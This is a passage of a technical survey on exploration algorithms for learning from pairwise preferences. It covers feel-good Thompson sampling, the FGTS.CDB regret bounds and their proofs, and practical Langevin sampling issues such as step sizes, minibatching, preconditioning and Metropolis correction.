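If action 2 is in fact bad, the bonus still favours the first model by 500 units of log probability over the whole run, so the agent has to keep retrying action 2 to collect evidence against that model. If action 2 earns 0.2 and the squared errors have weight 1, this takes roughly 760 tries and loses about 230 in reward. This loss grows in proportion to λT and the initial delay in proportion to 1/λ, so setting λ to order 1/√T balances the two.

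Inflated Gaussian noise also counteracts pessimism, but it widens the sampling distribution in every direction, which adds a factor of √d to the regret bound. The feel-good term shifts probability only towards parameters that predict higher reward.

*High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) distinguishes a second type of bonus, which includes only the highest reward a model predicts for the current round instead of summing over the whole history. It needs a different proof. In Zhang's example, λ would have to be about 28 to give the first model a 50% chance of being drawn, though the bonus would not grow over time. However, the target distribution then depends on the current options, so the agent cannot draw a model before seeing them.

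### Feel-good sampling from comparisons

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Li, Zhao and Gu, 2024) adapts the method to comparisons. In the contextual dueling bandit, the options are responses to a prompt, and rewards are linear in d known features. The algorithm, FGTS.CDB, draws two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, independently from two different target distributions and shows the judge the best response under each parameter.

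The target for draw j is

p_j(θ) ∝ p₀(θ) · exp( Σ { η log σ(y⟨θ, x⟩) + μ [ max_a ⟨θ, φ(a)⟩ − ⟨θ, φ(b_j)⟩ ] } ),

where the sum runs over past rounds. As before, x is the feature difference between the first response and the second, and here y is 1 if the first won and −1 if it lost. The maximum runs over the responses available in that round, and b_j is the rival, meaning the response that the other draw selected. With η = 1 and μ = 0, both targets are the ordinary posterior.

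Zhang's bonus does not subtract the reward of a rival response, which is needed when learning from comparisons. For example, if response A has a single feature equal to 1 and response B has the feature equal to 0, the bonus without a rival is max(θ, 0), which favours positive θ and therefore A. Subtracting 1 from both features leaves every feature difference unchanged, and so does not affect the meaning of the judge's answers, but the bonus becomes max(0, −θ) and favours B. Exploration would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of origin. With the rival subtracted, both codings give the same bonus. Li and colleagues give a related reason, that the judge's answer depends on the difference between two rewards, and add that without the rival their proof would contain error terms that are hard to control.

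The theorem sets η = 1/4 and μ = 1/(10e^B √T), where B bounds the length of θ and feature vectors have length at most 1. Each answer therefore gets a quarter of its usual weight, which roughly doubles the spread of the draws. The bonus is small at first. With B = 1 and T = 10,000 rounds, μ is 0.00037, so after 99 comparisons the bonus multiplies the density by only about 1.04 for each unit of predicted gain. Li and colleagues' simulations, which sample with Langevin steps, also performed well with μ = 0.

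### The bound and its lower limit

Counting the average loss of the two responses, Li and colleagues prove that the expected regret for any true θ is at most

10 e^B d√T · [ 2 − log p₀(θ*)/d + log( L/√d + √(T/d)/(5e^B) + T/(2√d) ) ],

where L bounds how fast the log prior can change. Up to logarithms, this is of order d√T for a fixed B. With two features, B = 1 and a uniform prior on the unit disc, the bound falls below the largest possible loss after about 130,000 rounds. The bound for Randomized Preference Optimization needed more than ten billion on a problem of that size.

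They also prove that no algorithm can improve the dependence on d and T. If the available feature vectors fill the unit ball, every algorithm has expected regret of at least d√T/(24√2) for some θ, once T is large enough. The proof uses a θ with d small coordinates, each either positive or negative, and T comparisons spread over d directions cannot determine all the signs.

The constants in the two bounds still differ greatly. With ten features, B = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the lower bound is about 29 and the upper bound is about 257,000, although regret cannot exceed 20,000. Part of the gap comes from the factor e^B. Reward differences can reach 2B, so κ is about e^(2B) and e^B is about √κ, the same dependence on κ as for Randomized Preference Optimization.

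This factor is probably an artifact of the proof. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) proves a bound for an optimistic algorithm in which κ multiplies only a lower-order term. The leading term depends on the slope of the link function where the best option is compared with itself, which is 1/4 in the Bradley–Terry model. This makes sense because a learning agent increasingly compares good options with each other, and the answers are then close to coin flips. The proof for FGTS.CDB, by contrast, assumes the smallest slope in every round.

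### How the proof works, and where it needs exact draws

Write a_j for the response that draw j selects. The loss from showing a_j splits exactly into an estimation error minus a feel-good term:

loss_j = ⟨θ_j − θ*, φ(a_j) − φ(b_j)⟩ − F_j,

F_j = max_a ⟨θ_j, φ(a) − φ(b_j)⟩ − max_a ⟨θ*, φ(a) − φ(b_j)⟩.

F_j is the draw's predicted gain over the rival minus the best response's true gain. A pessimistic draw makes F_j negative, so −F_j is the pessimism term of the Gaussian analysis. The proof must control both parts without assuming that θ* came from the prior.

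**The estimation error.** The agent picks a_j because θ_j rates it highly, so the errors of θ_j and the choice of response are correlated. A decoupling inequality removes the correlation. If θ̃ is a fresh, independent draw from the same distribution as θ_j, then for any λ > 0

E⟨θ_j − θ*, x_j⟩ ≤ dλ + (1/4λ) · E⟨θ̃ − θ*, x_j⟩²,

with x_j = φ(a_j) − φ(b_j). Choosing the best λ shows that the correlated error is at most √d times the root-mean-square error of an independent draw on the same comparison. The inequality holds for any distribution, but the proof takes θ̃ from the target p_j. That is the first use of an exact draw, since θ̃ has the target distribution only if θ_j does.

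The feel-good term F_j contains θ_j and the rival, but not a_j. The rival depends only on the other draw, which is independent of θ_j given the history, so the proof can also replace θ_j with the fresh draw θ̃ here. This step again requires θ_j to follow p_j exactly. It also requires the two draws to be independent, so two neighbouring states of a single Markov chain would not suffice, even if each had the right distribution.

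**The potential.** What remains is to bound the squared error of θ̃ minus its feel-good term, summed over all rounds. Let L_j(θ) be the loss of θ in one round, meaning minus the expression in curly brackets in the formula for p_j, and define

Z_t = E log E_{θ∼p₀} exp( −Σ [ L_j(θ) − L_j(θ*) ] ),

with the sum over the first t rounds. Z_t measures how well the parameters in the prior do, on average, compared with the truth. Since p_j is the prior reweighted by the exponential of past losses, the change from one round to the next is an average over the target:

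Z_t − Z_{t−1} = E log E_{θ̃∼p_j} exp( −[ L_j(θ̃) − L_j(θ*) ] ),

with the losses now those of round t alone. A parameter that predicts the new answer badly lowers Z, and one that promises a large gain raises it. Li and colleagues turn this into

E[ c · ⟨θ̃ − θ*, x_j⟩² − F_j(θ̃) ] ≤ (Z_{t−1} − Z_t)/μ + 32μB², with c = ηe^(−2B)/(18μ).

The argument relies on exact sampling in two more places. The reweighting formula must describe the distribution that the agent samples from, including every past answer and the full bonus, and the one-round change must be an average over that same distribution. The potential depends on the target distribution, not on the sampler, so if the sampler draws from a different distribution, the potential bounds the errors of draws from the target rather than those of the agent's actual draws.

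Setting 1/(4λ) = c cancels the squared errors. The potentials then telescope when summed over rounds, leaving only −Z_T/μ and a term of order e^(2B)dμT. −Z_T is at most of order d log T because parameters within a distance of about d/T of the true parameter fit nearly as well as it does, and a smooth prior gives them enough weight. Choosing μ proportional to e^(−B)/√T balances the two terms and gives the theorem.

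### Rewards that are not linear

The only property of linear rewards that the estimation step uses is the number d in the decoupling inequality. For other classes, Li and colleagues define the decoupling coefficient dc as a number that makes the same inequality hold for every λ and every joint distribution of parameters and pairs of responses. With K responses it is at most K(K − 1)/2, the number of pairs. The regret is then at most of order

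e^B √( T · dc · log(1/m) ),

where m is the prior weight of parameters within a distance of order 1/T of the truth. For N linear reward models with a uniform prior, this gives √(dT log N) for a fixed B.

The formula applies to neural networks, but the resulting bound is too loose to be useful. A network with 100,000 weights has log(1/m) of at least order 100,000, and 32 responses give a dc of up to 496. Even ignoring constants, the bound is uninformative until T exceeds about 50 million.

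Li and colleagues leave the extension to trajectories for later work. One obstacle is computing the maximum in the bonus. For a short list of responses, this takes one pass through the list. For trajectories, the maximum is the value of the best policy under θ, so the sampler would have to solve a planning problem each time it evaluates the density. The bonus also makes sampling harder because it can add peaks to the density. With a normal prior, the plain posterior has a single peak because the logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood is concave in θ. The bonus is a maximum of linear functions and therefore convex, so adding it to the log density can remove that concavity.

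### Sampling action values for trajectories

Like PbTS, the algorithm in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) compares trajectories, samples from the plain posterior, and has a regret bound. Instead of a reward and a transition model, the agent samples a function that gives the value of every action at every step. It runs the policy that picks the highest-value action, compares that policy with the previous round's, and updates the posterior over value functions.

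The regret bound is of order κH√(T · E_B · log N), up to other logarithmic factors. E_B is a Bellman eluder dimension, the length of the longest list of surprises in the mismatch between an action's value and the reward plus the next state's value. For linear value functions with d features, the bound becomes κHd√T, which grows more slowly with d than the PbTS bound.

| Algorithm | Distribution sampled | Feedback on | Kind of regret | Order for d linear features |
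|---|---|---|---|---|
| PbTS | posterior over rewards and transitions | trajectories | average over the prior | κd^(3/2)√T, plus learning transitions |
| Feng and Fu's algorithm | posterior over action values | trajectories | average over the prior | κHd√T |
| Randomized Preference Optimization | widened Gaussian around the fit | trajectories | worst case | √κ d^(3/2)√T, with a planner |
| FGTS.CDB | two posteriors with feel-good terms | single responses | worst case | √κ d√T |

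The guarantee depends on Feng and Fu's assumption that the agent knows the transition probabilities. The agent needs them to compute how well a value function explains the judge's answers, because it must first recover the reward the function implies, which is an action's value minus the expected value of the next state. Feng and Fu argue that the agent could estimate the probabilities by counting transitions, with errors of about 1/√t after t rounds. But errors shrink at that rate everywhere only if the agent keeps visiting every state and action, and ensuring such visits is the purpose of exploration.

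They also enlarge the class of value functions until it contains every possible posterior. The enlarged class is still linear when the original functions are linear, but they concede that a finite class may become so large that the bound grows in proportion to T. They give κ = 2 for the logistic link, but that is the value for a linear link on rewards scaled to [0, 1]. The value for the logistic link grows exponentially with H, so the bound is much weaker on long tasks than κ = 2 implies.

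### Tilting the choice of response instead

Whereas a feel-good term changes which reward the agent draws, Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026), in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*, keep the plain posterior and change what the agent does with the draw. Their algorithm, TS², samples an action with probability proportional to μ(a) · exp(βf(a)) instead of taking the best action under the drawn reward f. Here μ is a fixed reference distribution. This resembles fine-tuning a language model to answer well while staying varied and close to a reference model. As β grows, TS² approaches ordinary Thompson sampling.

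They measure regret against the same kind of distribution computed from the true reward, not against the single best action. In each round the regret is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another), divided by β. Up to logarithms, the Bayesian regret of TS² is at most

min( √(DT), βD ),

where D is about d² for d linear features. With d = 10, T = 10,000 and β = 1, the two expressions are 1,000 and 100. At a fixed β the regret therefore grows only logarithmically with T.

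That does not contradict the lower bound of order d√T, because the benchmark is easier. A small error in the reward can switch a maximizing agent to a different action, and the loss is proportional to the error. If the agent samples instead, the same error shifts the probabilities only slightly, and the loss against the target distribution is proportional to the error squared. Squared uncertainties sum to about log T, while unsquared uncertainties sum to about √T.

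The proof swaps the true reward and the posterior draw, so like PbTS it needs exact posterior draws and a true reward drawn from the prior. It also needs exact sampling of the action. The results assume that the agent observes noisy numerical rewards, and Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh leave approximate sampling and experiments to future work. They cite an earlier analysis in which an agent that learns from comparisons and samples from its best current fit achieves logarithmic regret.

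## Sampling reward parameters with Langevin steps

FGTS.CDB and PbTS need samples from distributions whose densities are easy to write down but hard to sample from. Langevin sampling needs only the gradient of the log density, and ordinary training already computes most of that gradient. The agent runs gradient descent on its training loss, adds Gaussian noise to every step, and acts on the final parameter. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Langevin Monte Carlo for Contextual Bandits*, propose this instead of drawing the parameter from a Gaussian. They argue that a Gaussian draw with a general covariance takes on the order of d³ operations, and that a Gaussian may fit the posterior badly when the reward model is nonlinear.

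### The Langevin step

Write the target distribution as exp(−U(θ)), up to a constant. For the plain posterior, U is the loss on all past comparisons minus the log prior. One Langevin step is

θ ← θ − δ∇U(θ) + √(2δ) · ξ, with ξ ~ N(0, I).

In the one-parameter example, where A won seven comparisons out of ten, the gradient is θ + 10σ(θ) − 7. At θ = 0 it equals −2, so with δ = 0.1 the gradient moves θ up by 0.2, and the noise adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.45. Near the mode at 0.58 the gradient is close to zero, so most of the movement comes from the noise. The posterior's normalizing constant, which makes exact sampling hard, does not affect the gradient, so the steps don't require it.

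The chain settles near its target because two flows balance there. When many chains run side by side with very small steps, the gradient carries them towards low U at a rate proportional to their density p times the slope U′. The noise carries them from crowded regions to sparse ones at a rate proportional to the slope p′. The two flows cancel everywhere when p′ = −pU′, which gives the target p ∝ exp(−U).

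Xu and colleagues use noise of size √(2δ/β), which changes the target distribution to exp(−βU). A β below 1 therefore adds noise and widens the draws, much as a larger β_t does in Randomized Preference Optimization. For linear rewards with numerical feedback, they prove a regret bound of order d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the best bound for ordinary Thompson sampling.

With steps of finite size the balance is slightly off. Suppose U is quadratic with curvature m. Each step multiplies the distance to the mode by 1 − δm and adds noise of variance 2δ. The variance s² that stays the same from step to step satisfies s² = (1 − δm)²s² + 2δ, which gives

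s² = 1 / (m(1 − δm/2)).

The correct variance is 1/m. In the one-parameter example, m is about 3.3, so a step size of δ = 0.1 makes the variance 20% too large, while δ = 0.005 makes it less than 1% too large. But with δ = 0.005, the chain takes about 280 steps to reduce the influence of the starting point to 1%, compared with 12 steps for δ = 0.1.

### The loop for comparisons

In each round, the agent

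1. starts from the θ at which the chain ended the previous round (in the first round, from a draw from the prior);
2. computes the gradient of the loss, which is the sum of (σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − y)x over past comparisons, with y = 1 for a win and 0 for a loss;
3. adds the gradient of the negative log prior, which is θ itself for a standard normal prior;
4. moves θ by −δ times the total and adds the noise;
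5. repeats steps 2 to 4 a chosen number of times and acts on the final θ.

For FGTS.CDB, the agent also subtracts the feel-good term's gradient, which is μ(φ(a) − φ(b)) for each past round, where b is the rival and a is the best response under the current θ. Since a depends on θ, the agent must find it again for every past round at each Langevin step. With 32 responses and 1,000 past rounds, this search requires 32,000 predicted rewards per step, compared with 1,000 predictions for the judge's answers.

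Starting the chain from the previous θ (a warm start) helps because one more comparison barely changes the posterior. After 1,000 comparisons, another win for A shifts the mode by less than 0.002, while the posterior is about 0.07 wide. A chain restarted from zero would begin almost nine widths from the mode.

A warm start also makes each draw depend on the previous one. If the agent takes too few Langevin steps, it acts on nearly the same θ in successive rounds. This is a problem when the opponent is the previous round's policy, as in Randomized Preference Optimization, because the two policies are then likely to be almost identical. The proof also requires that the opponent not depend on the current noise, which fails in practice because most of that noise is carried over from earlier rounds.

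FGTS.CDB needs two independent draws per round, so it runs a separate chain for each response. In the one-parameter example with δ = 0.005, the judge compares A with B only when the two draws rank them differently. This happens in 24% of rounds with independent draws, but in only 3% with neighbouring states of a single chain, which differ by about 0.1. Two chains with separate starting points and separate noise remain independent given the record, even if neither has converged.

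### Step sizes for a growing record

The curvature of U grows with every comparison, so a step size that works for ten comparisons becomes too large as more are added. Suppose each comparison adds 0.23 to the curvature, as the first ten do. After 1,000 comparisons the curvature is 231, and a step size of 0.005 makes the variance 2.4 times too large.

Once δm exceeds 2, each step overshoots the mode and lands farther from it than it started. With 2,500 comparisons, δm is 2.9. On a quadratic loss, the chain would diverge. The gradient of the logistic loss is bounded, so here the chain instead jumps back and forth between about −1 and 3.7. Roughly every second state ranks B above A, although the correct posterior has a mean near 0.58 and a width of 0.04, which leaves no real doubt that A is better.

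Shrinking the step size in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, solves this problem by keeping δm constant. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method for numerical rewards that does this. Because of the warm start, that method needs only a fixed number of Langevin steps per round. FGTS.CDB's simulations instead multiply the step size by 0.99 after every round. The table compares the schedules on the one-parameter example, with one comparison per round. Each entry gives the excess variance and the number of Langevin steps needed to reduce the influence of the starting point to 1%.

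| Comparisons n | Curvature | δ = 0.005 | δ = 0.4/n | δ = 0.005 × 0.99ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | +0.8%, 280 steps | +7%, 33 steps | +0.7%, 310 steps |
| 100 | 24 | +6%, 36 steps | +5%, 46 steps | +2%, 100 steps |
| 1,000 | 231 | +137%, 3 steps | +5%, 48 steps | about 0%, 92,000 steps |
| 2,500 | 576 | unstable | +5%, 48 steps | about 0%, 130 billion steps |

Wang and colleagues avoid the inner loop with TS-SA, an algorithm that takes one Langevin step using only the newest reward, then moves the stored parameter towards the result by a fraction of order 1/n of the distance. The stored parameter is a running estimate, so the agent adds separate normal noise with variance proportional to 1/n when it chooses an action. This works in a bandit where every option has its own parameters and its own count n. If all comparisons share one θ, the same rule would also shrink the noise along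 directions that no comparison has tested.

### The simulations with FGTS.CDB

Li and colleagues tested FGTS.CDB over 2,500 rounds on preferences simulated with the Bradley–Terry model. The true θ is a random vector of length 1 with d = 5, 10 or 15 entries, and the agent chooses among 32 responses whose features are all +1 or −1. The sampler starts with δ = 0.005 and uses μ = 0.002. The theorem prescribes a weight of η = 1/4 on each preference and feature vectors of length at most 1, but the experiment uses η = 1 and feature vectors of length √d.

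FGTS.CDB had clearly lower regret than four optimistic or perturbation-based algorithms, including CoLSTIM, in all three dimensions. Its results also varied least between runs. Li and colleagues chose the best of four exploration settings for each competitor, so the comparison does not rest on badly tuned rivals. They show the results only as plots, where the regret axis reaches between 1,600 and 3,000 with the competitors included and between 400 and 600 when only versions of FGTS.CDB appear. For scale, with five features there are exactly 32 possible responses, and an agent that picked among them at random would lose about 4,700. (The paper mentions both 10 and 30 runs per experiment.)

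The step-size schedule makes it unlikely that the agent was drawing from its target distribution for most of the run. After 1,000 rounds, the step size δ is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. In the one-parameter example, a single Langevin step then moves the chain 0.005% of the way to the mode and adds noise equal to 1% of the posterior's width. Over the remaining 1,500 rounds, the chain would move about 0.5% of the way with one step per round and about 42% with 100 steps per round. Even 100 steps per round would therefore yield less than one independent draw.

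With one Langevin step per round, the step sizes add up to at most 0.5, however long the run lasts. Along a direction constrained only by a standard normal prior, which has curvature 1, the agent therefore keeps 61% of its starting value forever. With ten steps per round, the limit rises to 5 and the agent keeps less than 1%. How well the sampler worked early on thus depends on the number of steps per round, which Li and colleagues do not report in either the preprint or the conference version.

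The schedule prevents the instability of a fixed step. In the one-parameter example δm never exceeds about 0.044, so the excess variance is at most about 2%. But the step size falls exponentially while the curvature grows only in proportion to n, so the agent eventually acts on two almost constant parameters. Regret stops growing if both favour the best response by then, but new answers can hardly correct one that doesn't. The simulations are probably better described as noisy gradient descent that explores for a few hundred rounds and then commits. This is sensible for 2,500 rounds with fixed preferences, but it would work badly if the judge's preferences changed.

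Li and colleagues also varied μ, the weight of the feel-good term, between 0 and 0.004. The regret hardly changed, and the agent did well even at μ = 0. They conjecture that the randomness of Thompson sampling already makes the agent try different pairs. The setup is also easy for plain Thompson sampling. Unlike in Zhang's example, where a safe action gives no information about a better one, all 32 responses share the same few coordinates, so comparing any two different responses gives information about many others.

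Chiang, Ishida and Sugiyama (*LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback*, 2025) used FGTS.CDB with stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling to choose language models for user queries. For each query, the agent picks two models, and the user says which answer is better. When they built the features directly from a general-purpose text embedding, regret kept growing at a nearly constant rate. It flattened once they fine-tuned the embedding on query categories and described each model by the categories it handles well. Poor features may therefore keep regret growing even if the sampler works.

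### Minibatches and variance reduction

Every Langevin step so far uses all n comparisons in the preference history. This includes the one Li and colleagues call a stochastic-gradient step, since their formula sums over all past rounds. Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling instead estimates the gradient by summing over a random minibatch of B comparisons and multiplying by n/B. The estimate is right on average but noisy, and this noise affects the chain in the same way as the noise added deliberately.

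In each step, the deliberate noise has variance 2δ, and the minibatch noise has variance δ² times the variance of the gradient estimate. Shrinking δ therefore makes the minibatch noise negligible relative to the deliberate noise, but δ may have to be very small. With 1,000 comparisons, B = 32 and δ = 0.4/n, the minibatch noise has 1.4 times the variance of the deliberate noise, and the chain's final variance is about 2.5 times the correct value. Reducing the excess from minibatch noise to 10% requires a δ of about 0.00003 and about 720 steps.

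Those 720 steps use 23,000 comparisons. A full-gradient chain with a 10% variance error also uses 23,000, in 23 steps of 1,000 comparisons each. The totals match because, under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of a judge's answer equals the slope of the link function, so the excess variance from minibatches is n/B times that of the full-gradient chain at the same step size. Plain minibatches save memory and let the agent make a small update without a pass over the entire record, but they do not reduce the total computation from a cold start.

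Variance reduction does. The agent stores a snapshot θ₀ and the full gradient there. At each step it computes the minibatch gradient at both θ and θ₀ and uses

(minibatch gradient at θ) − (minibatch gradient at θ₀) + (full gradient at θ₀).

For comparisons, each answer y appears in both minibatch gradients and cancels, leaving (σ(⟨θ, x⟩) − σ(⟨θ₀, x⟩))x. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, if θ is one posterior width from the snapshot, the difference between the two sigmoids is about 0.015, while the random part of a single answer is about 0.48, so the variance of the gradient estimate falls by a factor of about 1,000. With δ = 0.4/n, 48 steps then take about 4,000 gradient evaluations, including the snapshot, compared with 48,000 for full gradients.

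The saving lasts only while θ stays near the snapshot, so the agent has to refresh the snapshot as the chain moves and the record grows. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) reports that this method had more than 100 times the regret of the plain chain in a 40-dimensional problem with numerical rewards, and attributes the failure to an outdated snapshot.

### Preconditioning and underdamped chains

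With several parameters, the step size must be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, which makes the chain move slowly along directions with much lower curvature. In the example with policies A, B and C, where the judge has compared A with B 99 times and never seen C, the curvature is about 21 along the first feature and 1 along the second. With δ = 0.005, the variance along the first feature is a tolerable 5.5% too large, but the chain needs about 920 steps to settle along the second.

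More comparisons between A and B make this worse. After 1,000 of them, a chain with the schedule δ = 0.4/n needs 11,500 steps to settle along the second feature, but only 48 along the first. A chain with 50 steps per round would look settled in every direction the judge has tested, but its estimate of C's reward, which the agent needs to vary in order to explore, would barely move from round to round.

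Preconditioning rescales the steps so that all directions have similar curvature:

θ ← θ − δV⁻¹∇U(θ) + √(2δ) · V^(−1/2) ξ,

where V is the design matrix. In the example with 99 comparisons, V has 100 and 1 on the diagonal, so the rescaled curvatures are 0.21 and 1. With δ = 0.1, the variance is at most about 5% too large, and 220 steps are enough.

The match is imperfect because V does not account for how predictable the answers are, and the rescaled curvatures can still differ by a factor of up to κ. Using the actual curvature of the loss at the fit instead of V avoids this, and 44 steps then suffice in the example. Either way, the agent has to factor a d × d matrix, which is the d³ computation that Langevin sampling was meant to avoid. With ten features this takes about a thousand operations, but a Gaussian draw then takes about as few and needs no chain. Preconditioning makes most sense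 where the dimension is moderate and the target is far from Gaussian. Anand and Liaw found that it often made plain Langevin chains worse, and they suggest limiting how unevenly V⁻¹ spreads the noise.

Underdamped Langevin sampling attacks the same slowness without a matrix. It gives θ a velocity v:

v ← (1 − γδ)v − δ∇U(θ) + √(2γδ) · ξ, then θ ← θ + δv.

The plain chain moves along flat directions in a random walk. Most of its moves cancel, so covering twice the distance takes four times as many steps. An underdamped chain has a velocity, so it keeps moving in the same direction for a while. The plain chain needs a number of steps proportional to the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest, while a well-tuned underdamped chain needs a number proportional to the square root of that ratio. If the ratio is 231, its square root is about 15.

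The damping coefficient γ has to suit the target. If it is too small, the chain oscillates across the mode for a long time. For a direction of curvature m, the fastest setting is about 2√m, or 3.6 in the one-parameter example. Anand and Liaw report that plain chains beat underdamped ones in their linear problems. They give γ = 0.1, which may be too small for a fair test, and note that the gap depended on γ.

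### Correcting the step-size error

Metropolis correction removes the excess variance that remains after the chain has settled. The agent treats each Langevin step from θ to θ′ as a proposal and accepts it with probability

min{1, [exp(−U(θ′)) · q(θ′ → θ)] / [exp(−U(θ)) · q(θ → θ′)]},

where q is the probability density of a Langevin step between the two points. If it rejects the proposal, the chain stays at θ. In the one-parameter example with δ = 0.1, the agent rejects only about 4% of the proposals, and the 20% excess variance disappears in the long run. The agent can therefore use the large step and settle in about a dozen steps instead of 280.

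The factors q are essential because Langevin steps already favour points with low U. Anand and Liaw print a shorter rule that compares only exp(−U) at the two points. This rule would count the density twice, so the chain would settle near exp(−2U), which has half the correct variance. Their code may well use the full rule, and the corrected chain had the lowest regret in their main linear tests.

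Metropolis correction needs the exact change in U over the whole record, so it is hard to combine with minibatches. It also does not help a chain that has not had time to converge, and the agent cannot tell from the accepted and rejected proposals whether the chain is still far from the mode or on the wrong peak.

### Sampling a reward network

The Langevin step works for any reward that has a gradient. For a neural network with weights θ, the loss gradient of one comparison is

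(σ(r(τ) − r(τ′)) − y) · (∇r(τ) − ∇r(τ′)),

which standard software computes by backpropagation. A normal prior on the weights becomes the usual penalty on their squared size. A Gaussian draw for a network with 100,000 weights would involve factoring a matrix with ten billion entries, at about 10¹⁵ operations, while a Langevin step needs 100,000 random numbers and one gradient.

The total computation per round is still large. Anand and Liaw tested networks with two layers of 100 units or four layers of 50 on numerical rewards, making 100 updates in every round. They used only the plain Langevin chain for these tests because the more elaborate samplers would have taken too long. For preferences over trajectories, each comparison requires a reward and a gradient at every step of both trajectories. With minibatches of 32 comparisons, trajectories of 150 steps and two chains, 100 updates amount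 to 1.9 million network evaluations per round. Comparing single responses on the same schedule takes 12,800.

A second difficulty is that the posterior over weights has many peaks. Some are harmless, such as those produced by reordering the 100 units of a hidden layer, which changes the weights but not the reward. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings. Other peaks correspond to rewards that predict the same results for all past comparisons but give different rankings of trajectories the judge has never seen, so a good sampler should visit several of them.

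Langevin chains rarely move from one such peak to another. The crossing time grows roughly as e raised to the power of the rise in U along the easiest path between them. Suppose two networks fit the recorded comparisons equally well, but every path between them passes through networks whose average loss is higher by 0.01 per comparison. After 1,000 comparisons, U rises by 10 along the path, and e¹⁰ is about 22,000. After 2,000 comparisons, it rises by 20, and e²⁰ is about 485 million. A warm-started chain therefore explores the area around one peak and becomes less likely to leave as data accumulate. Running several chains from different random starts covers more peaks, and the method then resembles an ensemble with noisy updates.

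Minibatch noise adds to the problem. Anand and Liaw suspect that it already makes the agent explore, which may be why the feel-good term tended to hurt their networks. But this exploration does not follow the posterior, because its size depends on the batch size and learning rate, and nothing makes it larger in directions where the judge's answers leave the reward uncertain.

Sampling only the last layer avoids most of these difficulties. The agent trains the whole network as usual and uses the last hidden layer's activations, summed along the trajectory, as the features φ(τ). The reward is then linear in the last layer's weights. With a normal prior, the posterior has a single peak, and with 100 units the design matrix has only 100 rows, so preconditioning, Metropolis correction and even Gaussian draws are computationally feasible.

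The drawback is that the agent can be uncertain only about differences that the features represent. If the judge has compared only A and B, training does not push the network to distinguish C from B. If B and C end up with the same activations, every draw will assign them the same reward, and the agent will never have a reason to try C. The features also change whenever the agent retrains the network, so it has to recompute them for all past trajectories, along with the design matrix, before it can draw again.

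## How accurate the sampler must be

Every practical sampler has some error. A Langevin chain stops after finitely many steps, and a Gaussian has the wrong shape for a posterior built from comparisons. The acceptable error depends on how the regret proof uses the draws. Proofs that rely on optimistic draws use only their centre and spread, and allow constant-factor errors in both. Other proofs replace the agent's draw with a fresh draw from the target distribution. These proofs require the sampler to be close to the whole distribution, and the error they allow shrinks as the number of rounds T grows.

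### When the centre and spread are enough

Xu and colleagues prove their bound for linear bandits with numerical rewards. Their training loss is the sum of squared errors plus a penalty λ‖θ‖², so its gradient is 2V(θ − θ̂), where V is the design matrix and θ̂ the fit. One Langevin step is then

θ ← θ̂ + (I − 2δV)(θ − θ̂) + √(2δ/β) · ξ.

This is linear in θ and in the noise, so for a fixed record every draw is normal, with exact formulas for its mean and covariance.

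The theorem sets δ to a quarter of one over the largest eigenvalue of V. In the most-tested direction, each step then halves the distance to θ̂. In the least-tested direction, each step shrinks it only by a factor of 1 − 1/(2ρ), where ρ is the condition number, the largest eigenvalue of V divided by the smallest. The number of steps per round is

ρ · log(3R√(2dT log(T³/q))),

where R measures the noise in the rewards and q is the failure probability. With d = 2, R = 1, T = 10,000, q = 0.05 and a design matrix with entries 100 and 1, this comes to about 810 steps. They reduce the influence of the starting point to about 2%.

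Taking more steps cannot remove the remaining error, because the step size makes the variance in the most-tested direction settle at 4/3 of the correct value. With one feature, this excess variance alone gives a sampler error of 0.07. With 20 features, the number in Xu and colleagues' simulations, the error would be about 0.35 if all directions had the same curvature. The regret bound still holds, because the slightly wider distribution produces optimistic draws more often. In the analysis of Gaussian draws, the chance of an optimistic draw rises from 16% to 19%.

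A constant-factor error in the spread is riskier when the draws are too narrow than when they are too wide. At half the prescribed spread, the chance of an optimistic draw is 2.3%, which makes the bound several times larger, though it still grows as √T. At a fifth of the spread, the chance is about three in ten million, and the bound is useless for any realistic T.

*Provable and Practical* (Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to problems with many steps and unknown dynamics. Its algorithm follows RLSVI but replaces the normal noise added to each fit with a warm-started Langevin chain on the squared loss. The step size follows the same rule. With K episodes of H steps, the chain takes 2ρ log(4HKd) Langevin steps, which reduces the influence of the starting point to at most 1/(4HKd).

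With the noise level 1/√β set to order H√d, the draws are wider than the posterior by the usual factor of √d. (Xu and colleagues print a similar formula for 1/β, but their bound is consistent with 1/√β.) The regret is of order d^(3/2)H^(3/2)√T, where T is the number of single steps. This improves on the d²H²√T bound that Zanette and colleagues proved for RLSVI.

The main theorem holds with probability at most 88%, because a single chain gives an optimistic estimate only with constant probability. Ishfaq and colleagues address this by running M chains and using the highest of the M values. If each chain's estimate is optimistic 16% of the time, 27 independent chains all give pessimistic estimates less than 1% of the time. The extra chains also make it safer to clip values, as this algorithm does, because clipping is harmless when estimates are almost always optimistic.

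Both theorems require a number of Langevin steps proportional to ρ, which can grow with the number of rounds, as Xu and colleagues point out. This is plausible because an agent with low regret mostly repeats good behaviour, so V grows along a few directions while its smallest eigenvalue stays near λ. With H = 10, d = 10, 10,000 episodes and one untested direction, ρ can reach 10,000. The formula of Ishfaq and colleagues then gives about 300,000 Langevin steps for each step of the episode, at about a hundred operations each, while an exact normal draw takes about a thousand operations in total.

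In practice, Xu and colleagues used 100 steps in every round and had lower regret than the competing algorithms. They add that ρ stays bounded if the available options are diverse enough. Ishfaq and colleagues also built a version for neural networks, which uses minibatches and Adam. It matched or beat leading exploration methods on several hard Atari games, but the theorem does not cover this version.

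### A version for comparisons

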